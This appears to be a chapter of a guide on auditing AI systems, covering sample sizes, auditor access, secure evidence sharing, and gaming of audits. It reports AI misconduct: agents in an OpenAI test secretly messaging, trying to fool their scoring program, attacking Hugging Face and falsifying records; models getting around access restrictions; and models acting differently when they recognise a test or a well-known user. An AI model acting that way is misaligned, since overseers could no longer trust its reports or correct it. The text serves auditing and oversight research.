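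- The final model is the only one of the four that lets an auditor test how the system behaves.

An auditor should first ask for the final model to find out whether a system does harm, and then for the training records if they need to know why.

### How many cases are enough

An auditor can see every output and still get the wrong answer from too few of them. Imagine a hiring tool that in the long run advances 50% of men and 40% of women, a gap of 10 percentage points. An auditor who examines 100 men and 100 women probably won't find exactly 50 and 40, because chance affects who is in the sample. The usual 95% margin of error on the difference between two rates is:

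margin = 1.96 × √(*p*₁(1 − *p*₁)/*n*₁ + *p*₂(1 − *p*₂)/*n*₂)

Here *p*₁ and *p*₂ are the two selection rates, and *n*₁ and *n*₂ are the group sizes. With 100 people in each group, the margin is 1.96 × √(0.0025 + 0.0024) = 1.96 × 0.07 = 0.137, or about 14 percentage points.

| People in each group | Margin of error | Gaps the auditor could easily observe |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 14 points | From women ahead by 4 points to men ahead by 24 |
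| 1,000 | 4 points | Men ahead by 6 to 14 points |
| 10,000 | 1.4 points | Men ahead by 8.6 to 11.4 points |

About 9% of the samples with 100 people per group would show no gap or show women ahead, so an honest auditor with one of those samples could clear the tool.

The margin of error shrinks with the square root of the number of cases, so an auditor needs four times as many cases to halve it. The size of the smaller group also affects the margin far more than the size of the larger one. With 1,000 men and only 20 women, the margin is 22 percentage points, and adding 9,000 more men reduces it only to 21. This is why audits of hiring software have so much trouble with small racial groups.

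A larger sample doesn't help when the true result sits on the threshold. The tool in this example has a true impact ratio of 0.40 ÷ 0.50 = 0.80, exactly on the four-fifths line, so about half the samples will fall below the line whatever their size. An auditor should report the margin of error next to the ratio, so that readers don't treat 0.79 and 0.81 as different findings.

Auditors need much larger samples to detect rare failures. If a chatbot gives a dangerous answer once in 10,000 conversations, an auditor who runs 1,000 random tests has a 90% chance of seeing nothing wrong. After *n* tests without a failure, the auditor can be 95% confident only that the failure rate is below about 3/*n*. For 1,000 tests, that limit is 0.3%, or 3,000 dangerous answers in a million conversations. Testers therefore search for failures deliberately instead of relying on random tests.

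These formulas assume that the auditor drew the cases at random. If the company chose them, or if many applicants' race or sex is missing, a larger sample will only make the auditor more confident in a wrong answer.

### An experiment on access, data and computing power

Auditors and companies argue mostly about access to the model. Goyal, Cen and Ho, of Carnegie Mellon and Stanford, asked how much access matters compared with data and computing power. They couldn't hire hundreds of auditors, so they simulated them. Each simulated auditor was a probe, a small neural network that received some information about a model and had to answer an audit question about it.

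The researchers varied three things:

- Access began with the model's final answer. The next level added the score or probabilities behind the answer, and further levels added the model's hidden layers, which are the stages of calculation between input and output. The probe got the layers nearest the output first.
- Data meant the number of queries or transcripts the probe could use.
- Computing power meant the size of the probe.

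They trained a probe for every combination, 64 times over, and measured how well it did on three tasks.

| Task | Models under audit | Queries or transcripts | What helped most |
|---|---|---|---|
| Estimate the gap between two groups' average predictions | 1,650 small classifiers | 4 to 100 per estimate | Data and computing power |
| Spot answers that the developer has swapped | 1,500 small classifiers | 1 to 1,400 per model | Access |
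| Spot lies by a language model | 4 open-weight models with 24 to 72 billion parameters | 100 to 3,000 per model | Access, but mostly to one layer |

#### Fairness gaps

In the fairness task, a larger probe cut the average error by 0.02 to 0.10, on a scale where the largest possible gap is 1. More queries cut the error by 0.04 to 0.10 when the probe was fairly large. Access to the model's internals cut it by only 0.01 to 0.03. Goyal and colleagues explain that a fairness gap is a difference between two averages of the model's outputs, so the outputs contain what the auditor needs.

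#### Swapped answers

In the manipulation task, a dishonest developer receives a query and returns the model's answer to a different query. The researchers chose a substitute query for which the model made the opposite decision with similar confidence, so the swap was hard to notice.

They scored each probe by the chance that it would rate a swapped answer as more suspicious than an honest one, so 0.5 is guesswork and 1 is perfect. Probes that saw only the model's yes-or-no decision scored about 0.5, however much data or computing power they had. On average across the amounts of data and computing power, access to the raw score behind the decision added 0.08, the layer nearest the output 0.06 and the layer nearest the input 0.05. More queries helped up to about 100 per model, and larger probes rarely helped.

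Those gains add up to an average score of only about 0.69. Internal access made detection possible, but it didn't make it reliable.

#### Lies

For the third task, the researchers used transcripts in which a language model had either answered truthfully or followed an instruction to deceive. The hidden layer nearest the output improved the average score by 0.13, and each further layer added 0.01 or less. A company could therefore give an auditor most of the benefit by sharing only that layer.

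Extra data could make up for only part of the missing access. Probes with 3,000 transcripts and no hidden layers scored 0.90 on average, slightly below the 0.92 for probes with 100 transcripts and one hidden layer. Probes with both 3,000 transcripts and one hidden layer scored 0.98. Results varied by model, and on Mistral's model extra transcripts could replace the hidden layers.

The researchers then tried the probes on other kinds of lies, such as a model denying that it knows something when a user reveals a harmful purpose. With full access and all the data, the average score fell from 0.99 to 0.67. On one kind of lie, probes for two of the models did no better than guessing. More training data often made the results slightly worse, probably because the probes had learned the peculiarities of the lies in that data. An auditor with excellent access and a detector that looks nearly perfect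 could still miss kinds of lies that the detector wasn't trained on.

#### How far the results reach

In the first two tasks, each model took only five numbers as input and had learned from invented data. A commercial language model is millions of times larger, so a regulator can't use the figures to decide how many queries to demand. The simulated auditors were also unrealistic. In the fairness task, the probes learned from 1,155 models whose gaps the researchers already knew. A real auditor would have no such collection and would simply subtract one average from the other to find the gap.

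Probe size is also a poor measure of the cost of computing power in practice, which comes mostly from running long tests and reading the results. The probes also could not be used to retrain a model, inspect its training data or interview its developers. Goyal and colleagues acknowledge that other methods might get more out of the same resources.

The general pattern is still believable. More outputs help an auditor answer questions about a model's outputs if the auditor can trust them, but they won't settle whether the outputs are genuine. A company that refuses to open its model could reasonably offer a fairness auditor ten times as many queries instead, but an auditor who suspects cheating should not accept that trade.

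### The case against black-box audits

Casper and colleagues argued in 2024 that black-box access is not enough for a rigorous audit of any advanced system. Their main reason is that an auditor who understands the model's internal computation could, in principle, rule out a whole class of faults, which no number of queries can do.

They also describe more practical advantages of seeing inside:

- An auditor with white-box access can calculate how each small change to an input would affect the output, and so search for attacks much more efficiently. Several of the most effective attacks on closed models such as GPT-4 came from researchers who had built them on an open model first.
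- Further training can expose an ability that refusals hide, because a small number of harmful examples can undo most of the safety training in a language model.
- An auditor can test a model and its filters separately. If a chatbot is safe only because a filter catches its worst answers, a customer who gets the model without the filter needs to know that.

One of their examples is a chatbot that might tailor its answers to a user's politics. An auditor who can only query the model can compare its answers to conservative and liberal users. With access to the activations, the auditor can also use a classifier to check whether the model's internal state records the user's politics. If the classifier can't find that information, the model is less likely to be acting on it. This is stronger evidence than similar answers, although the classifier may not be good enough to find the information.

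There is also a case for giving auditors outside-the-box access, which includes a developer's training data, code and internal test results. Researchers who examined widely used training datasets found hateful and sexual material, including child abuse, that others had overlooked. Access to the developer's code saves auditors time, because working out how to train a large model further can take weeks or months. An auditor who has read the internal test results can use the available time to test something the company hasn't tried.

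In *Auditing AI*, Cen and colleagues argue that black-box access is often "more than enough". They compare a black-box audit to a crash test, which shows how a car protects its passengers without anyone taking the engine apart. They are probably right about hiring tools, but the comparison fails for a model that may recognise the test and change its behaviour, because a car doesn't do that. On the other side, Casper and colleagues admit that methods for interpreting a model's internals are imperfect, and the poor results on unfamiliar lies suggest that this was still true in late 2026.

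#### The auditing game

A 2025 experiment tested the disagreement in practice. Researchers gave a language model a hidden objective and challenged teams of auditors to find it. According to Goyal and colleagues, auditors with the model's weights and training data found the objective, while the team that could only send queries did not.

This supports the case for deeper access, but it was a small test. Only one team had to rely on queries, and another team might have been luckier or more skilled. The successful auditors had both the weights and the training data, so the result doesn't show which they needed. If the data mattered most, a company could help its auditors a great deal without giving them access to the weights.

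#### What frontier companies have granted

Outside evaluators had not yet tried white-box access on a closed frontier model by January 2026, according to *Expanding External Access To Frontier AI Models For Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (2026), which Casper co-wrote. The paper describes three levels of access, and it recommends the highest for models much more capable than their predecessors. That level includes the model's internals and more than 20 working days to study them. Companies could clearly already provide the middle level, according to the paper. Brundage and colleagues found in the same month that access to closed models still depended on what each developer chose to allow.

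### The investigation at OpenAI

An investigation in the summer of 2026 is an example of such negotiated access. In July, OpenAI was testing AI agents on ExploitGym, a set of tasks in which an agent must break into a program through a particular flaw. OpenAI meant to keep the agents apart, but about 1,200 of them found a way to exchange messages. Some had impossible tasks and began looking for ways to fool the program that would score them. Around 700 agents went on to attack Hugging Face, mostly hoping to learn how the scoring worked.

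OpenAI invited three outsiders to study what the agents had done: Hjalmar Wijk and Ajeya Cotra of METR, and Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research, another AI safety organisation. They worked at OpenAI for six days in total. They took no fee but used about $400,000 of free credits for OpenAI's models, according to METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026).

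#### What the investigators could ask and see

The two sides agreed on seven questions:

1. Which models took part, and what were they for?
2. What instructions did the agents have?
3. What did they do, and in what order?
4. How did they reason about it?
5. Did they try to conceal their actions?
6. Did they work together?
7. Did the test itself contribute to their behaviour?

OpenAI asked for the last question. The others closely resembled questions that METR had already proposed for investigations of this kind.

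The agreement left out some of the most important matters. It did not cover how the behaviour had arisen in training, whether it was part of a wider pattern, or whether the agents would have done something worse in other circumstances. It also excluded OpenAI's safeguards, internal investigation and planned repairs. It covered only the period from June 26 to July 13, although agents had been using unauthorised message boards in training since May, and their intrusion into OpenAI's own systems continued after July 13.

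The investigators eventually received more than 70,000 messages and files that the agents had exchanged, and about 1,300 transcripts of the agents' actions and reasoning. They couldn't search OpenAI's systems themselves, but they could ask for more data.

The investigators also couldn't query the main model, which was unreleased and accounted for about 95% of the agents. OpenAI had deactivated and encrypted it after the attack and said its own researchers couldn't use it either. That was a sensible precaution, but it meant the investigators could only read records of what the model had done. They couldn't, for example, rerun it with a solvable task to find out whether it would still have cheated.

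#### How the second and third visits changed the findings

OpenAI had planned a single visit of two days. It invited the investigators back twice after they pointed out gaps in the data.

| Visit | What the investigators had | What they could conclude |
|---|---|---|
| July 29–31 | About 80 transcripts at first, then 200 more; the full set of messages arrived late on the last day | Too little for confident conclusions |
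| August 5–6 | The same transcripts and messages, with more time to study them | A better grasp of the agents' reasoning and the kinds of messages they sent, but not of how well they had coordinated |
| August 15–16 | About 1,200 transcripts from a broader search, some of which they already had | A nearly complete account of who wrote what, and of the joint projects that led to the attack |

OpenAI had picked the early transcripts by searching for signs of the break-in. A search like that finds the attack but can easily miss what led up to it.

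On their second visit, the investigators discovered how much data they were missing when they drew 100 messages at random and searched their transcripts for the agents that had written them. Of the 15 messages about the attack, they could match only three to an agent, and OpenAI later matched three more. Since 15 messages are too few for a good estimate, OpenAI repeated the check with about 300 and concluded that the transcripts covered roughly 30% of the activity. After the third visit, the investigators could match 99 of 100 newly sampled messages to an agent in their data.

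Any auditor who depends on records that the company has selected can check them by taking a random sample from one source and looking for the same events in another. Financial auditors do this when they pick delivery notes from a warehouse and check that each one appears in the accounts.

With the fuller data, the investigators corrected some basic misunderstandings. The word PHASEONE kept appearing in the messages, and they had taken it for a stage of one of the agents' projects. On the third visit they learned that it was part of an agent's name, and that one agent with this name had organised much of the work. They also learned that the agents had falsified some records in about 7% of the transcripts, although every case they found was a small test.

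Greenblatt wrote afterwards that the investigators' understanding of what had happened had "shifted greatly" during the last visit (Jackson and Ford, 2026, *The report into OpenAI’s escaping models reveals a deeper problem*). They had warned in both earlier drafts that important evidence might be missing, and on August 3 they had asked for broader data. OpenAI chose to continue with the data they already had because collecting more would take substantial time. If OpenAI had not later reversed that decision, the public would have read the version from the second visit.

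#### Reading more than anyone can read

Many of the transcripts ran to millions of tokens (fragments of words), so three people couldn't have read them in six days, or even in six months. They gave most of the analysis to AI agents running on GPT-5.6 Sol, an OpenAI model. OpenAI raised their usage limit from 40 million to 400 million tokens a minute. An auditor with the same files but without this computing power could have read only a tiny part of them. Computing power mattered much more here than it did for the simulated auditors in the study by Goyal and colleagues.

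The AI agents were poor assistants. One left a large amount of data out of a chart, and the investigators didn't notice for some time. Another reported nonexistent differences between two sets of transcripts. The agents produced well over a thousand pages of analysis, and the investigators could check only part of it. METR thinks a competent person with enough time would have avoided most of the errors.

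The choice of model was also a problem, because about 5% of the agents in the attack had run on GPT-5.6 Sol. METR found that the model often adopted the point of view of the agent it was reading about. In one case, its analysis didn't make clear that an agent had been deceptive in submitting malicious code to Hugging Face under a harmless description. The investigators did not catch the model lying, but they weren't confident they would have noticed. Checking a sample with another developer's model would have reduced this risk, but OpenAI would have had to send transcripts outside the company or run the other model on its own systems.

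#### Precedent or warning

METR called the exercise an "excellent precedent". OpenAI had given outsiders access during its own investigation, shown them the agents' unedited reasoning and answered their questions at a busy time. The newsletter Platformer pointed out that no law required OpenAI to publish so much detail. California's law on frontier AI does require companies to report critical safety incidents, but Goyal and colleagues note that it defines them too narrowly to cover this one.

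Jackson and Ford drew the opposite lesson. Three investigators had six days to explain the first major escape of its kind, and the company responsible chose them and decided what they saw. Greenblatt himself half-jokingly called the work a "slop-vestigation" because it relied heavily on AI. Cotra wrote that the public should not have to depend on companies to invite investigators or share data voluntarily.

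A footnote in the report partly supports the critics. In it, METR says it knew its work might discourage developers from inviting outsiders in future, and that this affected some of its decisions during drafting, editing and redaction. METR stands by its substantive conclusions, but the footnote documents the pressure on auditors who work by invitation.

The critics are right about access. The outsiders' conclusions depended on how much OpenAI gave them and when, and the change between the second and third visits is hard to explain otherwise. Still, without the invitation there would have been no outside account. A better agreement would keep the cooperation and start with the data from the third visit. It would also tell the investigators how the company had selected the records, let them draw their own samples, and extend their stay automatically if a check showed that much was missing.

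### Access to staff

The investigators also spoke at some length with nine OpenAI researchers. Records rarely show how they were produced, and these conversations filled some of the gaps. The researchers explained how OpenAI had assembled the sets of transcripts, which the investigators needed to know to judge what was missing. Several said the models had been creating improvised message boards since at least May. One mentioned that OpenAI had trained the agents to cooperate with other agents in certain cases, which might explain why they followed instructions from strangers on a message board.

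That last remark may be the best clue to what caused the incident, but the investigators couldn't follow it up because the cause was out of scope. Chiodo's advice to Krywko that auditors need people more than documents is sound but incomplete, because auditors also need permission to act on what those people say.

A company's staff can help auditors check material that they cannot see directly. Of about 20 million stored entries, the investigators received only the 1.2 million that looked like messages. An OpenAI researcher helped them examine the rest and confirm that it did not contain intentional communication. This was much better than an assurance from the company, though they still depended on an employee.

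Interviews can also be unreliable, because employees may repeat what they have heard from colleagues, or speak carefully if a manager is present or the company decides whom the auditor meets. It helps if the auditor asks for people by role, such as whoever was on call when the first alarm went off, speaks to them alone, and compares their accounts with records from the same days. The audit report should separate what the auditor verified from what the company said. METR does this throughout. For instance, it writes that OpenAI "attested" that the transcripts were unredacted, and separately that the investigators noticed no sign of redaction.

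### Sharing evidence securely

Companies can let an auditor use sensitive material in several ways that don't involve the auditor taking it away, though they often talk as if they had to choose between protecting their secrets and opening them to an auditor.

The simplest option is a secure room on the company's premises. Casper and colleagues compare it to nuclear inspection, in which the International Atomic Energy Agency sends more than 300 inspectors from about 80 countries to work inside nuclear facilities. An auditor on site can study the model freely, and the weights never leave the site. The drawbacks are the cost of travel and the company's control of the building.

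Auditors can do much of the same work through remote access. The developer sets up a connection that lets the auditor run tests on the model's internals but not copy the weights. The developer might also provide a mock model and mock data, which the auditor uses to write tests for the developer to run on the real ones. Remote access has to be designed carefully, because some internal values would let a clever user reconstruct part of the weights. Casper and colleagues therefore want a process in which a developer can object to a particular request and someone else decides whether to allow it.

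Contracts can limit the remaining risk. Financial auditors see their clients' most sensitive figures under confidentiality agreements, and the law punishes those who trade on what they learn. AI developers already trust thousands of employees with their secrets, and rivals regularly try to hire those employees. Casper and colleagues suggest that staff may leak more than auditors would. This makes it harder for developers to justify refusing access on grounds of secrecy, at least when the auditor accepts the same restrictions as staff.

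#### Proof from hardware and mathematics

Auditors or the public may also distrust the company, doubting that it ran the right test on the right model. Brundage and colleagues list this among the difficulties of outside testing. They give the example of a developer compressing a model to make it cheaper to run, which a tester may be unable to detect.

*Attestable Audits* (2025) proposes a solution that relies on a trusted execution environment, a sealed part of a computer that keeps its memory encrypted even from the machine's owner. It works in three steps:

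1. The developer loads the model into the sealed environment, and the auditor loads the test code and the questions. Neither can read what the other has loaded.
2. The environment runs the test.
3. It produces a signed record of which model and which test gave the result, and the record goes into a public registry.

The developer keeps the model's weights secret, and the auditor keeps the test questions secret so that the developer can't train the model on them. A user can later check that the model answering their questions is the one that passed the audit.

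The signature proves that a particular test gave a particular result, but not that the test was any good. Everyone also has to trust the hardware maker. The method suits a fixed set of questions better than an open investigation, in which the auditor follows up on anything odd.

A zero-knowledge proof would remove the need to trust the hardware. It is a mathematical proof that a computer carried out a calculation correctly, and anyone can check the proof without repeating the calculation or seeing the model. Researchers have produced such proofs for some neural networks. But *Making AI-Assisted Grant Evaluation Auditable without Exposing the Model* (2026) reports that they still require too much computation to be practical for language models with tens of billions of parameters, and describes secure hardware as the more practical choice for now.

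None of these techniques would have solved the main problem at OpenAI. Secure hardware can guarantee that nobody altered a file after the company loaded it, but an auditor still has to find out which files the company left out.

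## Measuring without being gamed

An auditor who has obtained the evidence can still end up with a score that the system doesn't deserve. Suppose a bank's chatbot must never promise anyone a loan. The auditor asks it 500 questions and gets five such promises, a rate of 1%, but complaints suggest that customers get them far more often. Three causes could produce the same gap:

| Cause | What happens | How an auditor could tell |
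|---|---|---|
| Audit manipulation | The bank answers the auditor differently from customers, or hands over a better version | The same questions get worse answers when an ordinary customer asks them |
| Score inflation | Developers have tuned the chatbot to questions like the auditor's, perhaps in good faith | Everyone gets good answers to those questions, but new questions on the same subject get worse ones |
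| Evaluation awareness | The model recognises the test and behaves differently | The rate rises when the auditor makes the same task look like ordinary use |

Only audit manipulation involves a company deceiving the auditor, so the auditor should check for the other two before accusing anyone. They can also occur together.

### Audit manipulation

Meta keeps a public library of the ads on its platforms, which regulators search for scams. *Manipulation-Proof Oblivious Audits against Deceptive Model Providers* (Godinot, Azogagh and colleagues, 2026) cites a 2025 Reuters report that Meta tracked the keywords and celebrity names Japanese regulators searched for, repeatedly ran the same searches and deleted the scam ads that came up. The regulators then saw fewer scam ads, while Meta avoided the cost of checking advertisers systematically.

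A company can game any test whose questions it knows or can guess, because correcting a few answers takes much less work than correcting the system. Suppose an audit runs a hiring tool on 200 men and 200 women and allows their selection rates to differ by at most 5 percentage points. The true rate for women is 6 points lower. Each woman changed from "reject" to "advance" raises the women's rate by half a point, so the company passes after changing two of the 400 answers. Small groups make this even easier. If the audit included only 20 women, one changed answer would raise their rate by 5 points.

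An auditor's results can differ from customers' experience even if the company isn't cheating. For example, Facebook changed its algorithm without notice during a 2020 study of political polarisation, which could have misled the researchers whatever the company intended.

#### Questions the company doesn't recognise

An auditor can keep the test questions secret and replace them regularly. But when the model runs on the company's servers, the company can read every question the auditor sends. It is safest to assume that a question stays secret for only one run, unless the test runs in sealed hardware that hides the questions from the company.

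The auditor can also make the test hard to notice by using ordinary customer accounts, copying the length, spelling and timing of real questions, and mixing the important questions with everyday ones. The audit agreement should explicitly allow this, since a company's terms of service may forbid it.

A company that recognises an auditor's queries can make a failing system pass. Suppose the limit for breaking a rule is 5% of uses and a system breaks it in 10%. If the company recognises 80% of the auditor's queries and makes sure they get clean answers, only the other 20% show how the system really behaves. The auditor then sees breaches in 0.20 × 0.10 = 0.02, or 2%, of queries, and the system passes.

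| Auditor's queries | Share recognised | Breaches expected | Chance of seeing at least one |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30 | 80% | 0.6 | 45% |
| 1,000 | 80% | 20 | Almost 100% |
| 30 | None | 3 | 96% |

The last figure comes from the chance that all 30 unrecognised queries get clean answers, which is 0.9³⁰, or about 4%. The auditor who sends 1,000 recognisable queries will also find breaches, but will report a precise and wrong rate of 2%.

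Thirty queries can show that breaches happen but are too few to measure how often, since three breaches in 30 are consistent with a true rate from about 2% to 27%. A practical design therefore uses a large open test to estimate the breach rate and a smaller disguised test to check that estimate. If the disguised queries produce clearly more breaches, the auditor shouldn't rely on the open test.

#### Commitment to a fixed model

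A company might also give the auditor a better version than its customers get. Publishing a cryptographic fingerprint of the model before the audit makes this harder. The fingerprint is a short code calculated from the model's file, and changing even one weight would change the code. It should also cover the instructions and filters around the model, because the company can change the product's behaviour by changing those and leaving the weights alone.

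A fingerprint identifies the model the auditor tested, but it doesn't show that customers get the same one. Attested hardware can show this. An easier check is to repeat some of the audit questions later from a customer account. Language models often give different answers to the same question, so the auditor should compare the rates of bad answers rather than individual replies.

#### A protocol that hides the auditor's choice

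In August 2026, Godinot and colleagues published a protocol for auditing a company that knows about the test and wants to cheat. They assume that the company will not fix its model but can change any answer it gives the auditor. They also assume that a regulator can make the company follow the protocol, and that the auditor already knows the model's normal answers to a few questions, called canaries. The auditor might have collected these answers through a customer account. If the company changes its answer to a canary during the audit, the auditor has caught it cheating.

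The protocol uses private information retrieval, a technique for looking up an entry in someone else's database without the owner learning which one. It works like this:

1. The auditor and the company agree on a long list of cases, such as several thousand loan applications.
2. The company runs its model on every case and stores the answers. It gives the auditor a digest, a code that would expose any later change to the answers but does not reveal them.
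3. The auditor draws a random sample of cases and retrieves only those answers. The company can't tell which cases are in the sample.
4. The auditor calculates the gap between groups in the sample and compares it with the limit.

The company now has to make the whole list look fair, instead of correcting only the answers that count. It also needs a safety margin in case the random sample shows a larger gap than the list does.

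Let *g* be the true gap, *e* the permitted gap, *n* the size of the smaller group in the sample and *N* its size in the whole list. To pass an ordinary audit, the company must change at least (*g* − *e*) × *n* answers. Under the protocol, it can pass with a probability of at least 1 − *d* by changing this many:

(*g* − *e* + √(2 ln(4/*d*) / *n*)) × *N*

The square root is the safety margin, which shrinks as the sample grows.

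The researchers applied these formulas to models trained on three public datasets, assuming that the company wanted to hide half of its gap. They then calculated how often the canaries would expose it. With 50 canaries, the chances were:

| Prediction and groups compared | Ordinary audit | With the protocol |
|---|---|---|
| Reoffending, by race | 68% | 90% |
| Credit card default, by gender | 20% | 36% |
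| Hate speech, by language | 1.5% | 2.8% |

The protocol roughly doubled the chance of detection in most settings, but detection remained very unlikely for hate speech. The gap there was under one percentage point and the smaller group made up only 8% of the data, so the company needed to change few answers.

The doubling also depends on how cautious the company is. The formula gives a number of changes that is enough to pass with the chosen probability, but fewer might also work. By the paper's figures, the safety margin was larger than the permitted gap in all seven settings, so the researchers had the company erase its whole gap instead of half. That alone doubles the share of answers it changes. A company willing to fail about half the time would change about the same share as in an ordinary audit, and the canaries would catch it no more often.

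Retrieving an answer takes about a millisecond from a 128-kilobyte database, which can hold about a million yes-or-no answers, and under four seconds from an eight-gigabyte one. Preparing the database takes extra time, and the company must run its model on the whole list, but the auditor learns no more about the model than in an ordinary audit of the same size.

The main weakness is that both sides know the list. A company could treat everyone on it fairly and everyone else as before, and only the canaries might reveal this. Godinot and colleagues would prefer to have the auditor send encrypted questions, which the model could answer without the company being able to read them, but this still takes too much computation for most uses. Goyal and colleagues found that access to the model's internals offers another way to detect swapped answers.

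### Score inflation

A score can also improve more than the system does even if everyone is honest, because developers work on what they can measure, and any measure rewards some things nobody meant to reward.

Length is a simple example. HealthBench, OpenAI's test of health advice, gives points for each useful element in an answer, so longer answers have more chances to score. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) corrects for this by deducting 2.99 points for every 500 characters beyond 2,000, and adding points at the same rate for shorter answers:

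| Model | Average length (characters) | Raw score | Corrected score |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 2,313 | 58.4 | 56.5 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 1,764 | 55.6 | 57.0 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 1,760 | 56.9 | 58.3 |

GPT-5.5, the oldest of the three, has the highest raw score and the lowest corrected one. The correction seems reasonable, but the developer chose its size. An auditor should publish both scores, as OpenAI did.

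#### The Leaderboard Illusion

*The Leaderboard Illusion* (Singh, Nan and colleagues, 2025) examined score inflation on Chatbot Arena, a public ranking in which people compare answers from two anonymous models and vote for the better one. Some large developers could privately test many unreleased versions of their models and publish only the best result. Meta tested 27 before releasing Llama 4.

The highest of many scores is partly due to luck. Suppose 27 versions of a model are equally good, but chance moves each score up or down by about 10 points (one standard deviation). The highest score will be about 20 points too high on average. A developer who publishes only that score reports a real result, but readers who don't know about the other 26 will overestimate the model.

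The study also estimated that Google and OpenAI had each received about a fifth of all the data from the Arena, while 83 open-weight models had together received less than a third. Developers can train on this data, and in the study's experiments, training on it greatly improved a model's results on similar questions.

By then the Arena already had a public scandal. In early April 2025, Meta advertised the second-place ranking of an "experimental" version of Llama 4 Maverick that it had tuned for conversation. The version it released to the public ranked around 32nd. The Arena's operator said Meta should have made the difference clearer, and it tightened the Arena's policies. But it disputed the study's charge of unfairness and defended private testing as a way for developers to learn which version people prefer. An auditor who accepts a company's test results should ask how many versions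 the company tested and see all their scores.

#### Training on cases like the test

Safety scores can be inflated in the same way. *Teaching Claude Why* (Kutasov et al., Anthropic, May 2026) compared several ways of reducing misbehaviour in older Claude models. Training a model directly on cases like those in a test improved its score on that test but not on separate audits. Other training carried over better. Training a model to advise people on ethical dilemmas reduced its own misbehaviour on a test of fictional dilemmas to about zero, although giving advice is a different task.

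Both kinds of training improve the test score, so an auditor needs a second measure of the same quality that the developers did not train for. Ideally, someone else designs it and it has a different format. For instance, if a model avoids deception in written dilemmas, the auditor could check whether it also reports honestly when it fails to finish a coding task.

A simple precaution is to write the test after training ends. OpenAI did this for several of its alignment tests of GPT-6 Astra. In one, the model ran into a warning or an access restriction while doing office work. GPT-5.6 Sol tried to get around the barrier in 64% of runs, compared with 19% for Astra. Astra can't have trained on this test, but OpenAI designed both the test and the training, so it could have trained Astra on similar situations. The test also loses this advantage for the next model, because that model's developers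 have already seen it.

Apollo Research has a broader concern about why visible misbehaviour is becoming rarer. A July 2026 study, summarised on Apollo's *Scheming research* page, found that the reinforcement learning that developers use on their products increases reward-seeking, or doing whatever the model predicts its grader will reward. A reward-seeking model could do well even on a completely new test if it inferred what the test was for.

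### Evaluation awareness

Models increasingly recognise when they are being tested. *EvalDetectBench* (Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues, 2026) gave 12 models 746 records, 413 from tests and 333 from real use, and asked which were which. The models scored from 0.76 to 0.89, where 0.5 is guesswork and 1 is perfect. Within each family of closed models, the newest scored highest. Chow (2026) reported in *Like US models, Chinese AI is learning to ‘game’ safety tests* that Chinese models had gone from almost no awareness of being tested to nearly the level of American models within a few months.

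These figures measure whether a model can recognise a test when asked, not whether it does so unprompted or changes its behaviour. Auditors can still use the method to find which of their tests are easiest to recognise, and then rewrite those.

Auditors cannot reliably tell from a model's reasoning whether it has recognised a test. In *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models*, Heidari, Memarian and Rabusseau (2026) studied six open-weight models and found an internal signal in each that separated test questions from real conversations better than chance. Yet at least 93.9% of each model's outputs on a test of honesty showed no sign that the model knew it was being tested, and the strength of the signal barely predicted which outputs did show such a sign. The signal may partly reflect format, since benchmark questions look different from everyday chats.

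#### Changes in behaviour

Some experiments show that recognising a test can change how a model behaves. In a November 2025 talk, *Eval Awareness is Becoming a Problem*, Marius Hobbhahn of Apollo Research described experiments in which researchers edited a model's reasoning. Covert misbehaviour increased when they removed passages about being tested and decreased when they added them. The change was statistically clear but partial, and Hobbhahn could not fully explain why.

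*Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness* (peralice, 2026), a quick test from November, found a larger effect in a newer model. The models had a task with a tempting shortcut, and one added line told them that the task was part of a benchmark of agent behaviour. With that line, Claude Fable 5.2 took the shortcut in 7% of runs instead of 34%, while its predecessor, Fable 5.1, dropped only from 57% to 53%. The author calls the work very tentative, and the comparison used a single task.

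By contrast, OpenAI researchers Hsu and Arnesen (2026) found in *Eval-production behavior gaps in agent safety and the role of eval-awareness* that telling models they were in a test made no significant difference, but telling them what the test measured did change the results. Success rates moved substantially in one direction when the stated purpose was correct and in the other when it was wrong. The two findings may be compatible, because the line given to Fable 5.2 also hinted at what the test measured. An auditor should therefore hide a test's purpose even if the model will recognise that it is being tested.

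Recognising a test can also make a model look worse than it is. All six models that Hsu and Arnesen studied did worse in safety tests than in comparable real situations. Britain's AI Security Institute gave GPT-6 Astra simulated hacking exercises with apparent access to the internet. Astra attacked outside targets in 60 of 499 runs when the rules didn't mention the internet, and in 2 of 500 when they ruled it out more explicitly. OpenAI reports that the model often considered whether the environment was simulated. If it attacked only when it correctly believed that nothing was real, the result is much weaker evidence of how it would behave in the real world. But models have also mistaken real systems for simulations, so believing that a system is simulated does little to excuse an attack.

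Developers often report how many tests a model recognised but not how much this changed the result. Anthropic found that internal signs of test awareness appeared to affect the model's choices in 43% of its audit transcripts for Claude Mythos 5.2, up from 36% for Claude Opus 5.5. In *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness*, cheema (2026) objects that the company gave little idea of how large the effect was, or whether it made the model look safer or less safe.

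#### Models that recognise the auditor

A model may also behave differently depending on who is asking. In *User awareness in frontier models* (Transluce, August 2026), Zhong, Raghunathan and colleagues gave Claude models the same tasks from 280 different users. The users fell into four equal groups: well-known people in AI, invented people with the same employers as the first group, celebrities from other fields, and invented members of the public. The model could see the user's email address, a folder with the user's name, and a short note on their background.

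The researchers compared the model's behaviour towards each person with its behaviour towards the general public:

| Outcome | Average change for well-known AI people | Change for Amanda Askell |
|---|---|---|
| Confidence that it would act as it had said | −1.4 percentage points | −5.0 points |
| Estimated chance of solving a hard problem | −1.5 points | Not given |
| Grade for an answer, out of 10 | −0.11 | Not given |
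| How often it reasoned before stating its confidence | +4.0 points | +25 points |
| Suspicion of a borderline request | Varied by person | −7.3 points |

Askell, who leads the training of Claude's character at Anthropic, and Ryan Greenblatt, who later helped investigate OpenAI's escaped agents, had the largest overall changes. The changes are a by-product of training and aren't evidence about the people themselves. They matter to auditors because a well-known safety researcher who tests a model under their own name may not see what an ordinary customer would see.

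When the researchers repeated the study on GLM-5.2, a Chinese model, an invented person with a Redwood Research address produced the second-largest change, so an employer's name can be enough to cause one. The people who produced the largest changes were mostly different from those for Claude, so an auditor can't rely on avoiding a fixed list of names.

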